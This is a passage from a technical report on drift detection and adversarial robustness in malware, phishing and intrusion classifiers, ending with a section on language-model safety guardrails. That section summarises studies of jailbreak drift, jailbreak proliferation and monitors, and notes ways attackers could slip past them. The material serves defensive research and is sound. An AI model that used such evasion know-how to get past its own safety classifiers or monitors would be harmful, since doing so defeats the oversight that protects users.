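Protection learned on old malware carried over to new malware for the pixel attack, where adding attacked old files to the training data cut the weaker version's success rate from 28.6% to 3.2%. Against MalGuise, the same approach helped only slightly and cut ordinary detection by more than half. Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other, and training against small pixel changes failed against larger ones.

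The success rates probably understate how often the attacks would succeed against malware in general, because they cover only files that all nine versions of the model caught before any attack. Those files were the easiest to detect, and in one month there were only 54 of them at the strictest threshold. The pixel attack, however, changed the image and not the program, so its 100% success rate doesn't prove that an attacker could build working malware with the same effect.

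Li and colleagues suggest combining two models, each trained on a different attack, and blocking a file if either flags it, but they have not tested this. If each model wrongly flags 1% of legitimate files, the combination would wrongly flag up to 2%. An operator could also raise an alarm when the models disagree. Both uses depend on how often a file that fools one model also fools the other. Their experiments don't show this, because they built each attack for the model under test.

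### Alarms that the attacker wants

An attacker can also exploit a working detector by setting off its alarm. With a chunk size of 500, sixteen disagreements in a row between the two models would raise the moving average from 2% to above the alarm limit of 5%. Unusual but harmless pages would be enough if the two models classify them differently.

At 80 labels a day, the default batch of 500 would keep the analysts busy for more than six days, so one false alarm a week would take up nearly all their time. If they label only 50 samples first, the attacker has to cause ten times as many alarms for the same effect. Limiting how much any one source can contribute to the average would also help, unless the attacker controls many sources.

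An operator may respond to repeated false alarms by making the detector less sensitive. Doubling θ from 3 to 6 doubles the smallest share of malicious samples that reliably sets off the alarm. If half the attacks fool the detector, that share rises from 6.3% to 12.5%, so a real campaign at 10% could then go undetected.

A fixed-length inspection list has a similar weakness. If analysts examine the 500 most drifted files each month, an attacker can push everything else off the list by submitting 500 files that drift even more. Yang and colleagues compared each malicious file with the ranking from an ordinary month, so their results do not cover this attack.

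### Poisoned data that imitate drift

Predict-Detect retrains on the items that arrive after an alarm, so an attacker who can set off the alarm also chooses when the system collects its next training set. If that set has 500 items and the attacker supplies 150 of them, they would make up 30% of it, compared with less than 2% of a training set of 8,000 pages. Sethi and Kantardzic left poisoning and interference with labelling to future work.

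Correct labels do not prevent poisoning. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues let the attacker add a hidden pattern to legitimate files and get them into the training set with their true labels. The classifier learned to associate the pattern with legitimate software, and the attacker then added the same pattern to malware. With the smallest permitted changes, 1,000 poisoned files raised attack success against the Windows classifier from 78% to 86%, and 4,000 files raised it from 72% to 88% on Android.

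When the attacker targets both the classifier and the detector, adding more poisoned files could make the attack less successful. CADE's autoencoder has to rebuild every training file from a short list of numbers, so it must keep the poisoned files apart from one another. This leaves little room near the legitimate centroid, and files with the pattern end up further out. On the Windows data, with a small autoencoder, the average distance of malware with the pattern from the centroid rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, it hardly changed, falling from 0.63 to 0.59. An attacker can avoid the problem by inserting fewer files.

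*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) considers attackers who imitate drift. Scattered corrupted items slow the classifier's adaptation to real changes. A coherent group of such items, which the paper calls an adversarial concept, can make the classifier adapt to a change that never happened, or reinforce old patterns so that real drift goes unnoticed.

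Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each item's features and label. For an item with features x and label y, the reconstruction error is

R = √[ Σ (x − x̃)² + Σ (y − ỹ)² ],

where x̃ and ỹ are the rebuilt values and y has one entry for each class. The detector averages R over small batches, calculates the trend, and signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps to predict the next. Two additions limit poisoning. One reduces the influence of extreme items on training, and the other switches off inputs that a built-in noise model attributes to corruption.

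Korycki and Krawczyk tested it on twelve streams against five detectors that track a classifier's errors. They either gave 5% to 25% of items a random wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 adversarial concepts of 250 items each. The table compares its robustness scores on the two network security streams with those of WSTD, the best of the five on both. Higher scores are better.

| Poisoning | Botnet attacks, WSTD | Botnet attacks, robust detector | Network intrusions, WSTD | Network intrusions, robust detector |
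|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial concepts | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial concepts, 5% to 30% of items labelled | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The robust detector ranked first on all twelve streams under both kinds of poisoning. Even 100 adversarial concepts amount to only 25,000 items, less than 1% of the intrusion stream, so a small amount of well-organised poisoned data can do a lot of damage to ordinary detectors.

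The scores in the table are probably the share of accuracy kept, which agrees with the paper's accuracy curves. The printed formula instead defines the measure as the share of accuracy lost, which would make lower scores better. It also divides by the number of poisoning levels twice, which would keep every score below 0.2.

The more serious limit is that the detector was tested on random wrong labels and computer-generated concepts, not against an attacker. An attacker who knew how the detector filters extreme items could try to stay just below the level at which it acts. The detector also needs labels for the items it learns from, so it could help protect the retraining step of Predict-Detect but couldn't replace the label-free alarm.

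### Is detecting attacks as hard as classifying them?

Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier, which seems to leave little hope for any detector. Suppose a predictor and detector together handle 90% of phishing and legitimate pages, even if an attacker changes up to eight features. For each of these pages, they accept the original and label it correctly, and they either correctly label or reject every altered version.

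Tramèr's construction yields a single classifier that never rejects and handles the same 90% against up to four changes:

1. If the pair accepts a page, return its label.
2. If the pair rejects it, search all pages that differ from it in up to four features until the pair accepts one, and return that page's label.

The search always succeeds because the original page is at most four changes from the altered page and the pair accepts it. The pair also accepts any other page the search finds, and that page is at most four changes from the altered page, so at most eight from the original. Within eight changes of the original, the pair accepts only correct labels, so the label of the page found is correct.

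With 46 yes-or-no features, the search covers 179,447 pages. With 2,381 features it would cover more than a trillion, so the construction is usually too slow to use. Tramèr uses it to check published claims. Of the 13 detectors he examined, 11 had reported results that would imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, which suggests that their tests were too weak. Conversely, a classifier that withstands four changes can be turned into a detector that withstands eight by rejecting any page that has a differently labelled neighbour within four changes.

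A secret detector falls outside the theorem, which covers pairs that withstand every possible change up to a certain size. Predict-Detect needs to withstand only the changes its attackers find, and it would not need secrecy if it withstood every change. This exemption lasts only while the detector stays secret, so it helps little with phishing, where 25 public pages may be enough to guess a feature.

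The alarm also has an easier task than the detectors Tramèr examined, because it has to classify a stream rather than each item. In the earlier example, where half the stream is malicious, disagreement exceeds the limit if the detector catches just over 8% of the attacks. Such a detector would fail badly by Tramèr's standard but still be useful. Rejectron benefits similarly from evaluating a whole batch at once.

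The theorem covers a fixed pair of models. An operator who retrains can instead accept some losses in each round and try to make each round take the attacker a lot of effort. In the test with a single attack, the attacker sent about 450 probes. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, about 270 malicious items would get through before retraining could start. An attacker who remembers earlier rounds needs fewer probes each time.

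Once the attacker knows enough to fool both the prediction model and the detector, the system raises no alarm and never starts retraining, unless the operator also labels a random sample that exposes the attack.

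## How does continual learning weaken the detector?

Between alarms, the published version of Predict-Detect compares the stream with two fixed models. An operator who wants to recover faster could instead use continual learning, as Read recommends, and update the predictor with every new batch of labels. Frequent updates can hide an attack even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector, because they change the errors, the training data and the measure of normal behaviour that alarms depend on.

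### A race between recovery and the alarm

Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, study a classifier that learns from each label as it arrives, next to a separate monitor that reads the classifier's errors. The monitor adds up evidence with the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − p₀ − δ).

Here e_t is 1 if the classifier got item t wrong and 0 if it got it right, p₀ is its normal error rate, and δ is a small tolerance that stops ordinary noise from building up. The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold λ. The Page-Hinkley test is similar but uses a running average of the errors in place of p₀.

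Suppose a phishing filter normally misclassifies 5% of pages and δ is 0.01. Each error adds 0.94 to the sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.06, so the sum usually stays near zero. If an attack then raises the error rate to 55%, the sum grows by 0.49 per page on average and would reach λ = 25 after about 51 pages. But if the filter learns to block the attack after 40 pages, the sum peaks at about 20 and then falls, so the detector usually raises no alarm.

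A milder attack that raises the error rate to only 30% would add 0.24 to the sum per page. The filter also learns more slowly when it makes fewer errors. If it needs 140 pages to recover, the sum would pass the threshold and reach about 34, so the monitor would detect this attack even though it missed the more severe one.

Minato and colleagues turn this into a condition for a missed alarm. If the burst of errors lasts W items and raises the error rate by Δe, the monitor misses it with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

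λ ≥ S₀ + (Δe − δ) · W + √[(W/2) · ln(W/ε)],

where S₀ is the value of the sum when the attack starts. The middle term is the evidence that the burst supplies on average, and the square root allows for luck. For the severe attack, with S₀ = 0 and ε = 5%, the right-hand side is 19.6 + 11.6 = 31.2. At λ = 50 a miss is certain, since even 40 errors in a row would add only 37.6. The condition covers only the burst itself. If the monitor runs for long enough afterwards, the sum will cross any threshold by chance, but that alarm carries no information about the attack.

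### Why the adaptive forest recovers so fast

The classifier in most of the tests is an Adaptive Random Forest of ten Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow as labelled items arrive. Each tree has its own ADWIN drift detector. When a tree's detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a replacement in the background, and when the detector confirms the drift, the forest swaps it in. The first swap happens as soon as any one of the ten detectors confirms a drift. After a 33-point rise in the error rate, the first swap came about eight times sooner on average than in a single adaptive tree.

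The swaps removed few of the errors. Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with parts of the forest's learning switched off, and found that ordinary updates inside the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, while the first swap accounted for 0.7%. The first swap still affected the alarm, because the sum was often close to the threshold. At λ = 50 and a 33-point rise, the monitor detected none of 100 changes with the full forest, 18 when the forest could make only its first swap, and 49 when it could make none. Blocking the swaps isn't enough, because the monitor still missed about half the changes without them.

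The evidence available to the monitor grows with the size of the change and then shrinks. The sum's average peak was about 5 for a 3-point rise in errors, about 33 for rises of 19 to 25 points, and 19 for a 50-point rise. With λ = 25, the monitor detected 92% of changes that raised errors by about 33 points, but only 4% of those that raised them by 50. This did not show up in older benchmarks because their changes were too small. In one popular artificial stream, for example, the largest change raises errors by 21 points.

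The largest comparison used artificial financial price series with 1,080 changes. A Page-Hinkley monitor detected 932 of them when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree, 913 with a static forest, which has no internal drift detectors, and none with the adaptive forest. EDDM, which tracks the distance between errors, detected 882 with the single tree and none with the adaptive forest. The differences are very clear, but the changes were simulated and the monitors received every true label before the next prediction.

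The static forest's visible errors lower its accuracy. After a simulated 50-point shift, it classified about 74.5% of items correctly, compared with about 98.5% for the adaptive forest. An operator who cares only about future accuracy should therefore prefer the adaptive forest and accept the missed alarm. But a security team usually wants to know that an attack happened, so it can search for the pages that got through during the first 40 items and warn the people who opened them.

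### Eighty-six alarms for one change

An adapting forest can also cause too many alarms. On a recorded stream of insect-sensor readings with one gradual change, the Page-Hinkley monitor raised 7 alarms with the single tree and 86 with the adaptive forest. At Predict-Detect's default of 500 labels per alarm, the 85 false alarms would use 42,500 labels.

The forest misclassified between 16% and 26% of the insect readings even before a change. These errors sometimes set off a tree's internal detector, and the forest then replaces a good tree with one that has seen little data. The new tree makes extra errors, which the outside monitor wrongly flags as drift. A higher threshold reduced the false alarms but also hid real changes. The 86 alarms come from a single recording, and Minato and colleagues could not test the difference for significance.

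### Keeping the monitor ahead of the classifier

Their remedy, the Decoupling Principle, is to make the monitor react faster than the classifier adapts. For a cumulative sum, this means setting the threshold λ below the peak that the evidence reaches before the classifier recovers. To choose λ, the operator simulates error jumps across the range of sizes that matter and records the peak each time. For each size, the operator finds the value that 95% of the peaks exceed. The lowest of these values becomes the threshold if it is high enough to keep false alarms within the allowed limit.

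For jumps of 20 to 40 points, this procedure gave a threshold of about 21.9. For jumps below 12 points, no threshold satisfied the false alarm budget. When Minato and colleagues extended the range to 50 points, the calibration failed in 62.6% of their repeated resamplings. The lower limit is a problem for security because, if malicious pages make up a tenth of the stream, an attack that gets all of them past the filter raises the overall error rate by at most ten points. The 12-point limit comes from one type of simulated stream, so the exact figure will differ on other streams.

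Monitors that compare an older window with a newer one avoid this particular problem because they don't have to add up evidence until it reaches a fixed total. ADWIN, one such monitor, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes with the adaptive forest, compared with 959 with the static one. But it has to check for changes as often as the forest's internal detectors do. By default in River, the software library used for the tests, the forest checks after every item and a separate ADWIN monitor checks only after every 32. With these settings, ADWIN missed more than half of the changes above 35 points.

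A window test can also fail when the classifier makes errors in normal times. KSWIN, which compares the distributions in two neighbouring windows, detected every change in the price series, where the classifier made no errors before the change. On streams where the classifier made ordinary errors, KSWIN raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 items and detected 71% of changes, while the cumulative sum detected 93%.

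Minato and colleagues also suggest an arrangement they have not tested, in which the outside monitor would decide when the forest may replace trees, and the forest would postpone its ordinary updates until an alarm. This would preserve the evidence but let errors continue until the alarm.

### Does the race affect a label-free alarm?

These monitors all use labelled errors, whereas Predict-Detect counts disagreements without labels, so extending the result to Predict-Detect is an inference. Predict-Detect has the advantage that its detector disagrees with the predictor immediately, while the predictor cannot learn from an attack until labels arrive, which may take days. If half the stream is malicious, the alarm in the earlier example sounds after about 40 items, long before an analyst has labelled anything.

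When an attack is small and labels arrive quickly, the models may adapt before the detector raises an alarm. In the earlier example with 5% malicious items and θ = 3, the disagreement average takes about 730 items to pass its 5% limit. If both models learn to block the attack within 300 items, the average reaches only about 3.8% and there is no alarm. The predictor has recovered in this case, so the operator is still protected but has no record of the attack.

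Training the detector on the predictor's answers would remove both the disagreement that reveals an attack and the detector's head start. Suppose an attack gets past the predictor every time and the detector catches 80% of it. The predictor labels every attack page as legitimate, so each update teaches the detector to accept more of them. Disagreement returns to normal while the predictor still misses every attack page. The predictor's labels are also free and available immediately, so the detector no longer has a head start.

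### Models that learn from their own answers

The best-documented collapse of this sort involves DroidEvolver, a malware detector for Android apps. Its linear models update themselves on labels they assign (pseudo-labels), so nobody has to label apps after the initial training. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) repeated its evaluation after removing sources of bias in the original experiments, and found that performance fell quickly as the system trained on its own mistakes. Their improved version, DroidEvolver++, uses stricter rules for accepting pseudo-labels.

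It did not solve the problem. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested it on five malware collections, along with other self-training methods and a new one the paper introduced, also called ADAPT. The table gives f-measures averaged over the test months or weeks. XGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

| Method | Android, 2019–21 | Android, 2012–18 | Windows, 2019–20 | Windows, 2018 | PDF files, 2012 |
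|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, never updated | 44.9 | 66.5 | 99.2 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| Adaptive forest, pseudo-labels | 34.0 | 61.1 | 97.5 | 69.7 | 29.7 |
| DroidEvolver++ | 34.7 | 42.3 | 90.8 | 76.9 | 60.8 |
| Insomnia | 49.8 | 68.1 | 97.2 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| MORSE | 41.2 | 75.3 | 98.8 | 89.8 | 97.4 |
| XGBoost with ADAPT | 57.1 | 73.2 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| XGBoost retrained on true labels | 68.3 | 85.5 | 99.6 | 93.1 | 99.2 |

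The adaptive forest is the same type of model as in the blind-spot tests, but here it trained on its own predictions. It ended up flagging 91.8% of legitimate software in the 2018 Windows files and missing 80% of the malicious PDF files. Both failures can result from the feedback described earlier, in which a model that starts out accepting too many malicious files, or rejecting too many legitimate ones, trains on those errors and makes more of them.

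The comparison with XGBoost is slightly unfair to the forest, since the models differ in more than their updates. On the older Android apps, self-training did improve on a random forest that was never updated, which scored 46.8. The adaptive forest and DroidEvolver++, which learn from the stream alone, had the worst collapses. Insomnia, MORSE and ADAPT keep the original labelled data in every training run.

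ADAPT also sets a separate confidence threshold for each class. Malware changes more than legitimate software, so a model usually becomes less sure about malware first, and a single fixed threshold would exclude much of the new malware from training. ADAPT moves each threshold towards the model's average confidence in that class:

new threshold = λ · average confidence + (1 − λ) · old threshold.

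With λ = 0.5, an old threshold of 0.8 and an average confidence of 0.6, the new threshold is 0.7. This λ is a weight and is unrelated to the alarm threshold. ADAPT also trains on blends of two samples and their labels, which brings the model's confidence closer to its real accuracy.

On all five collections, this did better than an XGBoost model that was never updated, but on both Android collections it stayed more than ten points behind retraining on true labels. Alam and colleagues also needed labelled data from later months to tune the settings for most collections. Their approach builds on a proof that self-training errors stay limited if the data change gradually. An attacker who changes all malicious pages at once breaks that assumption, and pages that the filter confidently accepts would still pass ADAPT's threshold.

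*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) assigns the labels differently. It trains on images of old labelled and new unlabelled Windows malware together, infers labels for the new files, and discards those that look unreliable. It then trains a separate classifier on a graph of each program's possible execution paths. LFreeDA matched the best existing methods that had received 300 true labels, which a company labelling 80 files a day could produce in less than four days. Predict-Detect would still need analysts to confirm an alarm, because labels inferred from the data are not independent evidence that the inferences are right.

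### Old attacks that return

Suppose legitimate pages have old domains and few outside links. A first phishing campaign uses new domains and few links, and a second uses hijacked old domains and many links. If the operator retrains the filter with only the second campaign as phishing examples, domain age no longer separates the two classes, so the filter learns to rely on the number of links. When the first campaign returns, the filter accepts all of it, although an earlier version blocked it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

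After an alarm, some adaptive systems start training from scratch, while others replace only a subtree or the weakest members of an ensemble, according to *The Window Dilemma* (2026). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that many detectors that track a classifier's performance retrain the classifier on a buffer of recent items and drop the oldest when the buffer is full. Predict-Detect's Algorithm 2 retrains both models on the newly labelled batch alone. If both models have forgotten the first campaign, they agree on every page of it and the alarm does not go off.

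Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, measured what happens when attacks return. They trained a small neural network to tell attacks from normal operation, using recordings from a laboratory optical network under six kinds of attack, including jamming signals and a device that squeezes the fibre. The model learned from 200 batches of 100 measurements for each attack, then went through the whole sequence again. They repeated this with 100 random orders.

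A network trained only on the first attack recognised it when it returned but failed on the others. The continually updated network learned each new attack, but its accuracy dropped again whenever an old one returned. Reversing the order of the second round made almost no difference, so forgetting did not depend much on how long an attack had been absent.

One remedy is replay, or training again on stored examples. If balanced accuracy on a batch falls below 90%, the system replaces some of the batch's normal measurements with stored attack measurements until half the batch is attacks. With replay, the network returned to its usual accuracy an average of 13.5 batches (1,350 measurements) sooner. A deeper network reached 95% balanced accuracy about 13 batches sooner than replay did, and combining the two methods worked better still.

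Recovery was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. The streams' 240,000 measurements were drawn from about 10,000 recorded ones, so the returning attack repeated the same measurements. Real attackers would probably change something. The operator also has to label each batch afterwards and recognise which stored attack it resembles.

Replay also does well on other security data. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on attacks against connected devices, and replay performed best overall. Synaptic Intelligence had almost no forgetting and trained efficiently. It stores no old data and instead discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier attacks. For malware, *MADAR* (2025) cites earlier work in which methods from image recognition did poorly and replay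 did better.

An average can hide the files that matter most to an attacker. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, count the samples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, which they call negative flips. Positive flips are the reverse. If the old model was the best so far,

forgetting = negative flip rate − positive flip rate.

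Suppose the old model caught 900 of 1,000 stored malicious apps and the new one catches 920. The new model catches 60 that the old one missed, but misses 40 that the old one caught. Forgetting, measured as the share newly missed minus the share newly caught, is 4% − 6% = −2%. This looks like progress, but an attacker can resend the 40 newly missed apps unchanged. In tests on three collections of Android apps, an update made detectors miss up to 3% to 6% of the malware they had previously caught, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

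Ghiani and colleagues reduced these losses by up to half by training the new model with a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, weighted more heavily on samples the old model had classified correctly. Detection stayed competitive in most cases. Before installing a new model, an operator can also find many lost detections by running it on an archive of confirmed attacks, which requires no new labels.

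Replay has a drawback for Predict-Detect. In the two-campaign example, a filter trained on both campaigns would accept only pages with an old domain and few links, so the first attack to get past it would already amount to data nullification. Replaying old attacks mainly when training the hidden detector would preserve the memory of them while revealing less to attackers who probe the system.

### Labels from where the detector points

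Disagreement sampling gives analysts many attacks to label. Sethi and Kantardzic report that, on a synthetic stream with 5% malicious items and a 5% labelling rate, 48% of the labelled items were malicious, compared with 4% under random sampling. The labelled set was nearly balanced but no longer resembled the stream.

A model trained on the labelled pages without correction will overestimate the probability of an attack. If those pages are otherwise typical of their classes, raising the malicious share from 5% to 48% multiplies the model's odds for "malicious" by about 17, so it would flag any page with more than about a 5% chance of being phishing. This did little harm on the synthetic data, where the classes hardly overlap, but it could block many genuine pages in a real stream. The weighting that corrects the accuracy check also helps here. In the earlier batch of 500, each labelled disagreement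 would count as 2.5 items in training and each labelled agreement as 36.

Weighting can't recover the attacks that fooled both models, because analysts seldom label them, so they usually enter no training set. Retraining teaches the models to block the attacks they disagreed about. The next campaign will probably contain more attacks that fool both models, and the operator, seeing fewer disagreements, may conclude that the system has improved.

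Ranking items by the model's own confidence can cause similar problems. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) examines systems that use such a ranking to choose 400 files a month for analysts, and measures how well the ranking finds errors. It also tests withholding the least certain predictions. Some confidence scores mark borderline malware detections as uncertain but don't flag confident mistakes, so the system withholds correct detections faster than errors.

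### A new reference from a few hundred items

As shown earlier, the small batch that Predict-Detect labels after an alarm makes its new disagreement limit too loose. The batch also comes from the middle of an attack, so the reference is wrong for the period that follows.

Suppose half of the 500 items are malicious, and the retrained models disagree on 2% of the legitimate items and 10% of the attacks. The new reference disagreement rate is then 6%. With 50 items in each band, chance gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so at θ = 3 the alarm sounds only when disagreement exceeds about 16%, compared with 5% at launch in the earlier example. If the next attack fools the detector 20% of the time, it must make up about 18% of the stream to set off the alarm reliably, compared with about 4% at launch.

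A larger batch can cause the opposite problem. With 5,000 items, the standard deviation falls to about 1.1 points, and the alarm sounds when disagreement is outside the range of about 2.8% to 9.2%. When the campaign ends and only 5% of pages are malicious, disagreement settles at about 2.4%, so the end of the attack sets off the alarm.

The reference for accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose cross-validation on the 500 items gives 93% accuracy. With 50 items per band, the standard deviation of accuracy is about 3.6 points, so at θ = 3 the system confirms an alarm only if accuracy falls below about 82%. If a new attack makes up 10% of the stream and always evades the predictor, a predictor that is right on 95% of legitimate pages is still 85.5% accurate overall. The system would label the items, find no significant loss and dismiss a correct alarm. The f-measure would reveal this attack,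 since the predictor catches none of it.

With only 25 labelled items, each of the ten bands would hold two or three items, so the rates would be almost meaningless. Sethi and Kantardzic do not test the reset separately, so their results don't show how many of the extra alarms with the old split came from poor references.

Disagreement can be measured without labels, so the operator can run the retrained models on archived legitimate pages that were not used for training, and on recent ones that analysts have checked, to see how often the models disagree. About 750 pages are enough to estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point. The limit should then be based on the expected fluctuation of the moving average, as discussed earlier. Old pages are no longer representative if legitimate sites have changed a lot, so the operator has to keep adding new ones.

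A frozen copy of the original detector would provide another reference. It would require one extra prediction per item, but it would not forget the attacks it learned at launch and could not drift towards the predictor's answers. It would also raise more false alarms as ordinary traffic changed, so the operator would need to confirm its alarms with labels and replace the copy from time to time. Knapińska and Furdek plan to build a system that combines a static and a continually updated model in this way, but have not yet reported results.

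## Can the design protect language-model safety classifiers?

Companies that offer chatbots often add a separate safety classifier, or guardrail, that reads users' prompts, the language model's answers or both, and blocks whatever breaks the company's rules, such as instructions for making a weapon. Attackers write jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, and share the ones that work. Staff can read only a tiny share of the conversations, so few jailbreaks are labeled. Phishing filters have the same problem with web pages. Like Sethi and Kantardzic, several groups have added a second model or signal, but they use it differently. The disagreement alarm is poorly suited to this setting.

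### How quickly safety classifiers go out of date

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, on 100 harmful requests and on three disguised versions of each. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of the plain requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three disguised sets. The test shows how badly a guardrail can handle attacks missing from its training data, but it doesn't measure how often new attacks appear.

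*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a dataset of 19,650 harmless prompts and 3,900 jailbreaks, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real chatbot conversations, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers generated the other 3,000 from 76 templates on a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. They drew ten a day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes, and usually attached a different harmful request to each.

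Piet and colleagues then trained a classifier on the first month's data, using a language model with three billion parameters, and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They call this classifier a detector, but in this report's terms it is the predictor, because it decides which prompts get through.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

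Next, they retrained the classifier every week on all the data so far. In one version people labelled every new prompt, and in the other the previous week's classifier labelled them. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when the classifier wrongly blocks 1% or 0.1% of harmless prompts.

| Policy | 1% of harmless prompts blocked | 0.1% of harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
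| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training matched human labelling, although it had made several malware classifiers collapse. Piet and colleagues attribute this to the slow drift. The dataset probably helped too, because each of its 76 templates appears about 40 times on average. A classifier that recognises a template's first few appearances can train on many more correctly labelled examples of it. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier, so the test included no prompts chosen to make it confidently wrong.

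The result was fragile even on these data. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, self-training caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% level, slightly fewer than a classifier that never retrained. Retraining on human labels still caught 99.8%. With only that first week labelled, self-training monthly instead of weekly caught 96.7%. Training only on the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about, a common way to save computation, also did slightly worse than not retraining, even after a full month of human labels. A model a third of the size caught 94.6% when retrained on its own labels and 99.7% when retrained on human ones.

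### A monitor that tests what a prompt does

Because self-training cannot cope with sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a second system, which they call active monitoring. It works in three steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer. If the answer is harmless, the monitor stops there.
2. A language model separates the prompt into the harmful request and the surrounding text that might be a jailbreak.
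3. The monitor combines that surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

The third step removes many false alarms, because if the model would have answered the original request anyway, the surrounding text usually won't get it to answer the other ten. The monitor needs no training or labels. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

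The weekly classifier was better on attacks that resembled its training data. Piet and colleagues report that 57% of the jailbreaks it missed had drawn a harmful answer and that the monitor could catch 75% of those. These percentages probably describe only about seven missed jailbreaks, since the classifier missed 0.2% of some 3,500. They fit four harmful answers out of seven and three catches out of four.

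A separate test gives much stronger evidence for the monitor. The researchers used two automated methods absent from the dataset to produce 2,800 prompts, about three quarters of which drew harmful answers. The monitor caught 51% of the successful attacks from one method and 79% from the other, while the classifier caught 10% and 14%. If such prompts had arrived in the ordinary stream, weekly self-training would have added most of them to the training data as harmless.

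Like the hidden features in Predict-Detect, the monitor uses information that the classifier ignores and an attacker can't easily fake. A general-purpose jailbreak has to work with many harmful requests, which is what the monitor measures. But someone who needs only one answer can write a jailbreak for that single request and avoid detection. An attacker could also get the chatbot to disguise its answer so that the moderation tool finds nothing wrong. The monitor reacts only after the chatbot has produced a harmful answer, too late to stop the first one unless the company holds answers back until the monitor has finished.

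### Recovery from a single example

Once someone finds a new jailbreak, the classifier has to learn to block the whole family of similar attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging defences by how well they do this from a handful of examples, since many published defences had failed within hours of release. Its benchmark has six attack strategies. For each, the defence sees a few successful examples and then faces new attempts with the same strategy and with a modified version of the strategy that it has not seen.

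All five methods they tested rely on jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model summarises how an example jailbreak works and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, making up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The best method retrained a guardrail that screens prompts, using these prompts and a set of harmless ones, then adjusted the blocking threshold to keep refusals at about their previous level.

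After one example per strategy, this cut the success rate of new attempts by 99.6% and that of the modified strategies by 93.6%, averaged over three chatbots. Most of the improvement came from generating variants. Retraining on the same single examples without variants left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 generation attempts per strategy.

These numbers are far better than one would expect from Predict-Detect's default of 500 labels per recovery, but the two tests measure different things. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, so their method starts after the steps that Predict-Detect's alarm and confirmation handle. They also wrote the modified strategies in advance. A real attacker would see which prompts the new guardrail blocks and adapt, perhaps over many rounds. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers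 who learn how the response works may find ways around it.

### Alarms for unfamiliar prompts

AdaptiveGuard adds an alarm to this kind of recovery. Its guardrail is a small language model with 137 million parameters, and the alarm measures the distance from a prompt's internal representation to the average representations of safe and unsafe training prompts. The method resembles CADE but uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system updates a small part of the guardrail's weights without a human confirming the alarm.

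In Yang, Fu and colleagues' tests, the alarm flagged 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The second figure depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, the alarm must have flagged about 3% of the others. At that rate, in a stream with one jailbreak per thousand prompts, only about 3% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks, and updating the guardrail to treat every flagged prompt as an attack would teach it to block ordinary users.

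An alarm for unfamiliar prompts also misses harmful requests that look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AdaptiveGuard with a system that the security company Sangfor uses to update its guardrail. The table shows f-measures on six threats that got past the guardrail in spring 2026.

| New threat | Sangfor's guardrail at the start | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's guardrail after six updates |
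|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 92.5 | 97.0 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 18.8 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.1 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 86.4 | 98.2 |

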